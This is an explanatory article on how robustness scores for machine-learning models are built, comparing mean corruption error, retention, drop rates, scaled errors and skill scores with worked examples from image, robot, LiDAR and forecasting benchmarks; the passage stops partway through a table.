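# Robustness scores for models: combining prediction quality with stability under distribution shift

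## What a robustness score summarises

A robustness score is a number, or a small set of numbers, that summarises how well a machine-learning model works when conditions differ from those it learned from. Engineers train a model on a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or recordings of traffic, and then test it on examples it has not seen. The model's clean performance is its result on test data that resemble the training data. When the test data differ systematically from the training data, the difference is called a distribution shift, and the result is the model's shifted performance. Shifted performance is usually lower than clean performance, by an amount that depends on the model and on the kind and strength of the shift. A thorough test therefore produces many results for each model, and a robustness score reduces them to a form people can use to rank models.

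Distribution shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals, as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The model was right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals and on 70.3% of images from a hospital outside the training set.

In statistical terms, a dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y, and a shift means that the training and test data come from different distributions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of tests for language models, factors p(x, y) into p(x) times p(y|x) and classifies shifts by which factor changes. If only p(x) changes (a "covariate shift"), the inputs look different but the task stays the same. For example, a photo of a dog should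 still be labelled "dog" when the dog is in fog. If p(y|x) changes, the same input has a different right answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. Most tests use covariate shifts, which is sensible because it is hard to say what a model should do once the right answer has changed.

### Where the shifts come from

The easiest way to obtain a distribution shift is to create one artificially. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used algorithms to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, snow and heavy compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each image. Synthetic corruption is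 useful because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much, and the original labels still apply.

Other shifts arise without anyone altering the data, as when two teams photograph the same kinds of object in different ways or two hospitals stain their slides differently. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" only for test sets of unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Natural shifts are closer to what a model meets in use, but researchers cannot say precisely what they consist of or adjust their strength. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

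A third method needs no new data. The experimenter ranks the contents of an existing dataset by some property and holds out the unusual end for testing. Translation researchers have trained models on short sentences and tested them on long ones, and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to driving scenes. Because all the data comes from the same source, differences in equipment or file format cannot affect the result. However, unusual cases may also be harder. Long sentences are difficult to translate even for a model that has seen many of them, so part of the fall in performance may not be due to novelty.

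### The table behind the score

Whatever the source of the shifts, a robustness score summarises a table with a row for each model and a column for each combination of shift, severity level and metric, plus columns for the clean results.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 93,800 simulated attempts to test seven models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Each model attempted 40 tasks under 22 perturbations, from a blurred camera to delayed motor commands, at three severity levels and with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random details of a run). That makes 40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 perturbed attempts per model, and each model also made 200 clean attempts.

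Severity levels are useful in such a table. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs only the robot's hardware and setup, the pooled success rate of nine models falls from 0.932 to 0.767 at the middle of five levels and to 0.509 at the highest. A single figure for "success under shift" could be either 0.767 or 0.509. Severity also affects models differently. Of Chen and colleagues' models, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean success rate under mild motion blur and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA was still near 68%, but OpenVLA-OFT fell to 2.2%.

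A robustness score also depends on the metric used to measure performance. Higher is better for an accuracy metric, such as the share of images a model labels correctly or the share of tasks a robot completes. Lower is better for an error metric, such as the share of wrong labels or the distance in metres between a car's predicted and actual positions. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, subtracting from 100% converts either kind of metric into the other, but the choice still matters if a score involves ratios. The table below shows two ratios for four of the seven robot models, calculated from the success rates that Chen and colleagues report. Retention is a model's shifted performance divided by its clean performance. The last column is its shifted failure rate divided by its clean failure rate.

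| Model | Clean success | Shifted success | Retention | Failures, clean to shifted | Growth in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 64.6% | 3.00% to 37.32% | 12.4 times |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 62.1% | 6.00% to 41.67% | 6.9 times |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52.3% | 5.00% to 50.33% | 10.1 times |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 50.2% | 21.00% to 60.32% | 2.9 times |

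Of all seven models, π0.5 keeps the largest share of its successes and also multiplies its failures the most. UniVLA comes last on the first count and first on the second. Both columns are correct arithmetic on the same attempts. A model that almost never fails on clean data has a tiny denominator, and almost any number of new failures looks enormous beside it. (Distances in metres have no ceiling to subtract from, so for them there is no equivalent "success" version to fall back on.)

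### Two models and no single answer

Even with one shift, one severity level and one metric, the numbers do not determine which model is more robust. Taori and colleagues show this with two hypothetical classifiers. Model A has an accuracy of 0.80 on the ordinary test set and 0.75 on the shifted one, while model B has 0.90 and 0.76.

B's shifted accuracy is one point higher than A's, but A's accuracy dropped by 5 points and B's by 14. A also has higher retention, at 93.8% (0.75/0.80) compared with 84.4% (0.76/0.90) for B.

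Taori and colleagues would like to call A the more robust model. Their reason is that clean accuracy confounds the comparison. B starts ten points ahead and arrives one point ahead, so its lead under shift may reflect general skill and no special resistance to the shift. (Their own remedy, effective robustness, compares a model's shifted accuracy with what a trend line over many models predicts from its clean accuracy.)

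Calling A more robust is a sensible use of the word, but B is more accurate on ordinary data, on shifted data and on any mixture of the two. If a share q of the inputs a deployed model receives are shifted and the rest are ordinary, A's overall accuracy is 0.80 − 0.05q and B's is 0.90 − 0.14q. B therefore leads by 0.10 − 0.09q, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1. Replacing A with the "less robust" B is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one measurement better and none worse.

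A's smaller drop makes its clean score a better predictor of its score under shift. A buyer who has seen only the clean results will overestimate B's shifted score by 14 points and A's by only 5. B's larger drop may also be a sign that it could fall below A under a stronger shift, though two measurements per model are thin evidence for that.

Official definitions tend to favour A. NIST, the US standards institute, describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and defines accuracy separately. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has a draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which it still lists as under development. One method in the draft is to measure the drop in performance and count the system as robust if the drop is below a threshold the assessor set beforehand. With a threshold of ten points,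 A would pass and B would fail. This result makes more sense if accuracy is tested separately, and the European standards bodies do seem to be moving in that direction. DIN, the German standards institute, lists separate parts of its *AI trustworthiness framework* for robustness and accuracy, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that anyone who claims it should specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For A and B, the "what" is accuracy and the "to what" is one particular test set, but a point of comparison is still missing.

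### The choices inside every score

A designer first has to choose what to compare a model's shifted performance with. One option is to report shifted performance on its own. Another is to divide it by the results of a fixed reference model, which gives each model's relative gain. This doesn't change the order of A and B on the shifted test, because the reference model's error is the same for both, so B ranks ahead whichever reference the designer picks. A third option is to compare each model with its own clean performance, which ranks A ahead. The first two options measure how good a model is and the third measures how little it changes, but all three are called robustness.

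Measuring clean performance also involves a choice. The usual practice is to test the model on held-out data from the training conditions. Koh and colleagues point out that comparing this result with performance under shift mixes the effect of the shift with differences in how hard the test data are. One of their datasets asks a model to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with European fields for training and North American ones for testing. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count for any model, even one trained locally. To isolate the shift, they prefer to keep the test images fixed and vary the training data. A model trained with some of the North American images reached 63.3% on that region, and one trained without them reached 49.6%. This 13.7-point gap is a fairer estimate of the performance lost to the shift than a comparison between continents,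 but measuring it requires labelled data from the new region, which people usually lack.

The next choice is how to average. Chen and colleagues give each of their 22 perturbations equal weight. Ten affect the camera image and two affect the physical scene, so image changes count five times as much as scene changes. An average can also hide a severe failure. OpenVLA-OFT keeps only 0.4% of its success when the instruction contains distracting text, but about two thirds under other changes to the instruction's wording. For this reason, some designers report the result for the worst group. Koh and colleagues tested a model that flags toxic online comments and measured an accuracy of 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst.

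The designer's remaining choice is whether to combine quality and stability into one score. Publishing a quality score based on relative gain beside a stability score based on how well each model preserves its own performance lets readers weigh the two themselves. A composite score gives a single ranking but fixes the exchange rate between them. Suppose the composite is shifted accuracy minus w times the drop. A then scores 0.75 − 0.05w and B scores 0.76 − 0.14w. They tie when w is one ninth, with B ahead for smaller values and A ahead for larger ones. The measurements don't determine w, so the designer has to choose it.

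### What makes a score standardised

A score is standardised when teams working separately would get comparable numbers. This requires them to use the same shifts, reference, formula and training rules.

Fixing the shifts means specifying their severity levels and seeds as well as their types, such as blur and noise. Chen and colleagues publish a manifest that does this for every task, and they pair each perturbed attempt with a clean attempt at the same task with the same seed. Hendrycks and Dietterich fix the reference by dividing every model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network for images. They remark that any baseline would do, but every paper has to use the same one, or the scores would be in different units. The formula matters for the reasons that A and B illustrate. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to fix all this in advance partly to prevent "moving goal posts and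 result cherry picking".

Training rules are the easiest of the four to overlook. A model trained on snow and motion blur will do well when tested on them, and the result will overstate how well it handles anything else. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they do. They allow training on other distortions and supply four extra corruptions for use during development. The WILDS rules are stricter. The main leaderboard is for entries that use the supplied data and default model designs, and models with extra training data go on a separate one. This helps readers tell whether an improvement came from a better training method or from more data. It also excludes training on more diverse data from the main leaderboard, although this was the one intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts in the experiments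 of Taori and colleagues.

Fixing the shifts does not make them representative. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which standard models lose a lot of performance, and left out others, including a driving dataset on which they found no substantial drop for the task they tried. That selection is reasonable in a benchmark meant to spur new methods, but it makes the average drop on WILDS a poor estimate of how much performance a model typically loses when deployed somewhere new.

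People use these scores to make different decisions. A researcher with a new training method wants to know whether it did more than raise accuracy across the board, so Koh and colleagues ask for clean and shifted results side by side. An engineer choosing a classifier for a safety-critical product, one of the uses Hendrycks and Dietterich had in mind, cares mainly about errors under the conditions the product will face. Someone trying to repair a robot is better off with the full table, because a single score will not show that the problem is in the instructions.

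Regulators and the companies they supervise are the newest users of robustness scores. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, from December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring both. Tamponi and colleagues complain that the law supplies no metrics or thresholds, and they doubt that one general standard could supply them. A filter that picks safe videos for children should stay precise, because letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. False alarms may be acceptable in a system for spotting shoplifters, as long as it keeps catching most of the thieves. A shift that raised false alarms without changing the catch rate would barely matter to the shop, but it would lower a score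 built on overall accuracy.

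## Comparing a model with a reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. An error rate of 40% could therefore be a good result in fog but a poor one on brightened photographs. Relative gain adjusts for the difficulty of each shift by dividing each model's errors by those of a reference model on the same images.

### The mean corruption error

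On ImageNet-C the calculation starts from 75 error rates per model, one for each corruption at each severity level. For each corruption, the experimenter adds up the model's five error rates and divides the total by AlexNet's total:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates from the mildest corruption level to the strongest, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% because it is compared with itself.

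Take ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet. In the original 2019 results its clean error was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its corruption errors ran from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur like frosted glass, and its mCE was 76.7%. So on a typical corruption ResNet-50 made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. (It did not misclassify 76.7% of the corrupted images, though the percent sign makes that an easy mistake.)

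Those scores are old, but researchers still use mCE, often with a different reference model. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test of Tamil handwriting recognition, divides a model's errors by those of VGG16-BN, another older image network. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reports mCE on two benchmarks of corrupted 3D shapes and plain average error on a third, following each benchmark's convention.

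### How the reference weights the shifts

Let E be a model's total error on a corruption and R the reference model's total error on the same corruption. The mCE is the average of E/R over all corruptions. This is a weighted sum of the model's errors with weights proportional to 1/R, so the corruptions on which the reference model has the lowest error get the most weight.

Suppose the reference model gets 10% of images wrong under extra brightness and 50% wrong under noise. Model C gets 20% and 40% wrong, and model D gets 8% and 56% wrong. C has the lower average error, at 30% against 32%. But D has the better score when each error rate is divided by the reference's and the ratios are averaged. C's ratios are 2.0 and 0.8, which average 1.40, while D's are 0.8 and 1.12, which average 0.96. If the reference got 40% wrong under both corruptions, C would have the better score, 0.75 against D's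 0.80.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that dividing by the reference model's result doesn't change how models rank on any single corruption. However, it can change how they rank on the average across corruptions, which is the number people quote.

This happens in practice too. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) tested models that label each point in a laser scan of a street as car, road, pedestrian and so on. They applied eight corruptions from the Robo3D benchmark at three severity levels and used a model called MinkowskiNet as the reference. Accuracy is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, and error is 100 minus accuracy. The table compares the reference with HARP-NeXt, a newer and faster model, on nuScenes-C, one of their two datasets. The ratios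 and averages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Corruption | MinkowskiNet error | HARP-NeXt error | HARP-NeXt ÷ MinkowskiNet | MinkowskiNet ÷ HARP-NeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 46.4 | 27.8 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Wet ground | 26.1 | 24.1 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Snow | 59.6 | 34.4 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Motion blur | 26.6 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Missing beams | 31.5 | 32.2 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Crosstalk | 73.4 | 32.7 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
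| Incomplete echo | 36.2 | 43.9 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Different sensor | 49.0 | 60.4 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Average | 43.6 | 40.1 | 1.06 | 1.22 |

HARP-NeXt has a lower average error than the reference, MinkowskiNet, but its mCE is worse (105.7% against 100%) because of motion blur. Over the other seven corruptions, HARP-NeXt's error ratios average 0.86. It is 38.5 points worse than MinkowskiNet under motion blur and 40.7 points better under crosstalk (interference from other laser signals). These differences nearly cancel in the average error but not in the mCE, where a point of error under motion blur counts 2.8 times as much as a point under crosstalk.

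The last column makes HARP-NeXt the reference instead, and now MinkowskiNet scores 122%. Each model is worse than the other when the other is the reference. (A geometric mean of the ratios would give the same order both ways.)

This weighting depends on the peculiarities of a single model on a single dataset. One could defend it by saying that if one model copes with a shift, errors there are avoidable and deserve a larger penalty. But motion blur carries about 18% of the total weight on nuScenes-C and only about 9% on SemanticKITTI-C, where it is the corruption that MinkowskiNet handles worst. Nobody chose this difference, and neither figure is based on how often a car's scanner meets motion blur or how dangerous the resulting mistakes are.

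### Scaled errors and skill scores

Forecasters divide a model's error by a reference model's error for a slightly different reason. The ratio has no unit, so they can average it over series measured in different units, such as megawatts and euros. Their usual reference is a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, in seasonal series, the value from the same point in the previous season.

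Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed how easily this goes wrong. When two consecutive observations are equal, the naive forecast of the second one is exactly right, and anyone who divides by its error divides by zero. Such repeats are common. One of their examples is the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, which include months with no sales at all. On their three example series, every accuracy measure they compared, except their own, ran into infinite or undefined values. Their own measure divides by the average error that the naive forecast made over the historical data:

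scaled error = (actual − forecast) / (average absolute change from one historical observation to the next)

The average size of these scaled errors is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. Its denominator is zero only if the series never changed. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors are, on average, about twice as large as the naive method's past one-step errors.

MASE solves the problem of units but only partly adjusts for difficulty. Its denominator comes from past data, so if the test period is unusually turbulent, every model's MASE goes up. A robustness score works better if it measures the reference model's error under the shifted conditions, as ImageNet-C does.

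Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, use this approach in a live test of forecasts of the next day's electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output in six European market zones. Their reference is the value from the same quarter-hour one week earlier, and they measure its error on the same days as the model's. The denominator can again be tiny, because on some days last week's value happens to be nearly right, so they add up the errors over all days before dividing. Suppose the reference's total error is 100 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and a model's is 50 and 5. The daily ratios are 0.5 and 5, which average 2.75, as if the model's error were nearly three times the reference's. Pooling the days gives 55/101, or 0.54. Adding up the errors over severity levels in the corruption error has the same benefit, since the reference may make very few errors under a mild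 corruption.

Many forecasters prefer a version in which higher is better, the skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's error / reference's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) computed skill scores over 100 forecasting tasks, using a seasonal naive forecast as the reference. The best model, Amazon's Chronos-2, scored 47.3% on forecasts of a range of possible values and 35.5% on single-value forecasts. *fev-bench* keeps each error ratio between 0.01 and 100 to limit the effect of extreme tasks, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) copies this rule.

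In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues also use the reference model to fill in missing results. When a model crashes on a task, they give it the reference's score, which counts as zero skill. This is sensible, but a model that crashes on a task can score higher than one that finishes it and does worse than the reference.

Small denominators still cause problems in current work. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares methods for predicting the outcome of language model training. On one group of runs, the ranking of methods by relative error at the final point correlated only weakly with the ranking by absolute error (a rank correlation of 0.237, where 1 means the same order). Several of those runs ended near zero. The denominator there is the value being predicted rather than a reference model's error, but dividing by a number near zero inflates the score in either case.

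Scaling can also change a method's rank considerably. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a simple forecasting rule that companies have used for decades ranked 2nd of 19 on average percentage error and 23rd of 25 on a scaled error. The choice of denominator may explain only part of the difference, because the scaled measure also squares the errors and the two tables include different methods.

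### Choosing the reference

A trivial rule takes the least computation of any reference and makes it easy to see whether a model is worth running at all. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) found that on two of their four datasets, Chronos-2 did no better on clean data than repeating the last value. This could easily have gone unnoticed if they had compared it only with other neural networks.

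A trivial rule predicts some quantities well and others badly. The top-ranked entry in EnergyBench has 13% of the reference's error on wind and 55% on electricity demand, but the reference is much weaker on wind, so these figures don't show that the entry is much better at predicting it. Demand follows a weekly pattern, which makes last week's value a strong forecast, while last week's wind is almost useless for predicting tomorrow's. Even copying yesterday's wind output reduces the error to 63% of the reference's. Genov and colleagues therefore treat their reference as a common unit and warn against reading it as a measure of difficulty. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) similarly argues that, in climate and weather, naive forecasts are more accurate for more predictable quantities and therefore harder to beat.

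Some trivial reference models ignore the input. A long-run average for the time of year gives the same forecast whether or not today's sensor readings are corrupted, so its error is the same under every sensor fault. Dividing a model's error by this constant does not adjust for how difficult each fault is. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention the extreme case of a baseline that is always wrong, for which the mean corruption error (mCE) is just the average error rate.

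A simple learned model is a harder reference to beat, and it can show how much an added input or component helps. Genov and colleagues ran ten forecasting models with and without weather forecasts as an input, using the version without them as each model's reference. Weather forecasts reduced errors by 64–73% for wind. For demand, they made little difference to most of the models and raised one model's error by 31%.

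Using an old standard model such as AlexNet as the reference lets people compare results across years, but it has two drawbacks. Once every serious model beats the reference by a wide margin, beating it means little, although the ratio between two models' scores on any one shift is just as informative. More seriously, the reference's strengths and weaknesses still determine how much weight each shift gets in the combined score, even when nobody would otherwise use the model.

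Comparing scores across papers also requires the same results for the reference model, and papers that name the same model may use different results. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, noted that research groups had processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and they specified which set of AlexNet errors they had divided by. Abou Haidar and colleagues retrained all their models, including MinkowskiNet, so 100% in their tables need not equal 100% in another group's. Dividing by a reference also hides random variation in the reference's own results. In *uTHCD-C*, which repeats training and testing on five splits of the data, VGG16-BN scores 1.00 ± 0.00 by definition, while the other models' scores vary by up to 0.33, and some of that variation may come from VGG16-BN.

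*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, uses the model with the lowest baseline accuracy as its reference, by analogy with AlexNet. This gives each of its two question sets a different reference, one with 85.3% accuracy and the other with 31.2%. An extra percentage point of error is about 7% of the first model's baseline error and 1.5% of the second's, so the same increase in error affects a model's score far more on the easier set. Adding a model weaker than the current reference would also change the reference, and therefore every model's score.

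The reference can also be the best available system instead of a simple baseline, which shows how much a new model must improve to match it. In EnergyBench, the closest equivalent is the set of forecasts that grid operators publish before the same daily deadline. Timestral, one of the leading single models, has about 85% less error on wind than a reference based on last week's output. But on wind and solar together, the best single models of its type have 16–22% more error than the operators' forecasts. The model forecasts are the same in both comparisons. However, a best-available reference goes out of date quickly, and the error ratios become less stable as its errors shrink.

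Later models do not make human performance obsolete in the same way, but it is expensive to measure. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 online participants, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. For each of 14 corruptions, they plotted accuracy against the amount of visual information lost, from none to all of it, with one curve for people and one for the model. They then defined two indices:

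- The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 minus the area by which the human curve lies above the model's, divided by the whole area under the human curve.
- The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the area by which the model's curve lies above the human one, divided by the whole area under the model's curve.

Suppose people are right 90% of the time over the milder half of the range and 50% over the harder half, and a model is right 95% and 40% of the time. The HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.70, or 0.93, and the MRSI is 0.025/0.675, or 0.04. A ratio of average errors would be 1.08, which reflects the model's slightly lower overall accuracy but not its lead on mild corruptions. Both indices divide by accuracy instead of error, which helps because people make so few mistakes on clear images that their error would be a tiny denominator.

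None of the models that Shen and colleagues tested matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the whole range of corruption levels, though a few were slightly ahead at some levels. People had only a fifth of a second to look at each image, a limit meant to make the comparison with neural networks fair. Without it, human accuracy would presumably be higher and every model's HMRI lower.

### Good scores for fragile models

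The formula for mCE does not include performance on clean images. Two models with the same errors on the corrupted images get the same score, even if one was nearly perfect on clean images and the other was poor. A model can therefore score well because it is better than the reference on both clean and corrupted images, even if it loses much of its own performance under shift.

One of Fischer and Alemi's ResNet-50 models, for example, had an mCE of 77.7%, much better than AlexNet's. But its error rate rose from 22.8% on clean images to an average of 61.5% on corrupted ones, which is 2.7 times as high. This is a larger relative increase than AlexNet could have, because AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and getting every corrupted image wrong would raise it by a factor of only 2.3.

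In the networks Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, mean corruption error (mCE) improved steadily from AlexNet to ResNet, and they concluded that higher accuracy in general explained most of the improvement. They proposed a second measure, Relative mCE, to isolate the decline in accuracy caused by corruption. Higher accuracy doesn't explain every gain, however. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4% against 76.7%) despite a slightly higher clean error (25.6% against 23.9%).

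Windmann and colleagues likewise found that forecasting models with low errors on clean data can degrade sharply when sensors fail. They report each model's clean error, its error under the worst fault, and its degradation. Comparing a model with a fixed reference is still useful for detecting whether it has become worse on both clean and shifted data. If an update doubled both errors, their ratio would stay the same, but the model's error relative to the reference would double.

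## Comparing a model with its own unshifted performance

An experimenter can find out how much a shift harms a model by dividing the model's performance under the shift by its own clean performance, instead of by a reference model's result. These scores measure stability, and they often rank models differently than mCE does.

### Drop, retention and drop rate

Let C be a model's clean performance and S its shifted performance, on a metric where higher is better. The simplest comparisons are:

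- absolute drop = C − S
- retention = S / C
- performance drop rate = 1 − S / C

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the absolute drop is 20 percentage points, retention is 75%, and the drop rate is 25%. Retention and drop rate always add up to 100%, so either one can be calculated from the other.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, proposed the performance drop rate (PDR) for tests of language models. They altered the instructions in a prompt, for example by adding typos, swapping in synonyms or appending irrelevant text, and measured the effect on 13 datasets. Some datasets score a model by its share of correct answers and others by how closely its text matches a reference translation. Clean performance also varied widely. A five-point drop could be trivial in one case and serious in another, so they divided by the clean score:

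PDR = 1 − (total score with the altered prompt / total score with the original prompt)

Both totals cover the same test questions. A PDR of 0.3 means the model lost 30% of its score, and a negative PDR means it did better with the altered prompt.

PDR cannot go above 1 but has no lower limit, so one extreme result can dominate an average. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna on altered prompts that had misled another model, T5-large. For one method of replacing words, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. A PDR of −1.39 corresponds to a score that more than doubled, but a few extreme values probably distorted this average. Vicuna probably scored close to zero with a few of the original prompts, and dividing by those scores produced huge ratios.

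Retention still has advantages over relative gain. It needs no outside reference model, so evaluators don't have to agree on one or obtain its results. It also isolates degradation, because a model gets no credit for being better than AlexNet on every kind of image. A buyer can also use retention to calculate accuracy under a shift from clean accuracy. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 80% retention will be right about 72% of the time under that shift.

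Averaging is also simpler because C is the same for every shift. A model's average retention on a dataset is its average shifted performance divided by C, so every shift counts equally, unlike in mCE.

### Accuracy ratios and error ratios

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 55%. Both drop by 5 points. The stronger model has the better retention, at 94.7% against 91.7%, but the worse error ratio, because its error rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the weaker model's grows by a factor of 1.125, from 40% to 45%.

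This happens whenever two models start at different scores and lose the same number of points. For the same reason, the robot model π0.5 could keep the largest share of its successes while its failures grew by the largest factor.

The appropriate comparison depends on the consequences of the failures. On 1,000 inputs, the shift causes 50 extra errors for either model. If every error is equally harmful, the shift does equal damage to both, and the absolute drop is the right measure. Retention makes more sense when counting successes, such as parcels a robot sorts correctly. The error ratio matters to a team that fixes each failure by hand. A team with enough staff for 50 failures per 1,000 inputs would face 100, while a team that already handles 400 would face 450.

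### Relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich's Relative mCE compares a model's increase in error with AlexNet's increase. For each corruption, the calculation is:

Relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

E₀ and A₀ are the clean error rates of the model and AlexNet, and the other symbols are the same as in the corruption error. Relative mCE is again the average over all corruptions. A score of 100% means that corruption adds about as many percentage points of error as it does for AlexNet, and lower is better. The score therefore measures each model's decline from its own clean result, but still expresses it relative to AlexNet's decline.

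The table shows both scores for several image classifiers. The last row comes from *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019), and the others come from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
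| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram photos | 14.6% | 45.7% | 61.8% |

ResNet-50 is far better than AlexNet on mCE but slightly worse on Relative mCE. From results like this, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. However, ResNeXt-50 beats AlexNet on both scores, and later models improved much more. Orhan compared two models with the same ResNeXt-101 design, one trained only on ImageNet and the other trained first on about a billion Instagram photos. The extra data raised clean accuracy only from 79.3% to 82.2%, but it cut Relative mCE from 91.1% to 65.6%. The 2019 conclusion therefore describes a few generations of networks rather than accurate models in general.

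It also depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's average error on each corruption, so it is possible to work back from the corruption errors to each model's accuracy on corrupted images:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Absolute drop | Retention | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.1% | 35.4 points | 37% | 1.81 times |
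| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 29.8% | 42.6 points | 41% | 2.55 times |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 37.1 points | 51% | 2.55 times |

ResNet-50's absolute drop is close to AlexNet's, so its Relative mCE is close to 100%. But ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet keeps only 37%. Even VGG-19, which looks clearly worse than AlexNet on Relative mCE, keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than AlexNet does. Anyone who measured growth in errors would conclude that robustness had got much worse. The same test results can therefore support the claim that robustness improved, stayed level or declined.

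Subtracting clean error also makes the corruptions' weights more uneven. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so in mCE a point of error under brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point under impulse noise. AlexNet's increase over its clean error ranges from 13.0 to 48.8 points, so in Relative mCE the factor is almost 3.8. The results can be extreme. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a Relative CE of 229% for JPEG compression, partly because compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points.

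### Resilience in laser-scanner models

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, tested 34 models that detect objects or label points in laser scans of streets. They report mCE alongside a retention score, the mean resilience rate (mRR). For each of eight corruptions, they calculate:

resilience rate = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + Acc₃) / (3 × clean accuracy)

Acc₁ to Acc₃ are the model's accuracies at three severity levels, and mRR is the average resilience rate over the eight corruptions. Kong and colleagues found that models with higher clean accuracy often had lower corruption errors, but that their resilience rates stayed flat or fell. They suspect that developers have been fitting models too closely to clean data.

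Four models on SemanticKITTI-C, one of their datasets, show how such a disagreement can arise. Accuracy is again measured as region overlap, and the averages under shift are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average shifted accuracy | mCE | mRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalsaNext | 55.8% | 44.9% | 116.1% | 80.5% |
| WaffleIron | 66.0% | 47.7% | 109.5% | 72.2% |
| SqueezeSeg | 31.6% | 21.1% | 164.9% | 66.8% |
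| SqueezeSegV2 | 41.3% | 27.0% | 152.5% | 65.3% |

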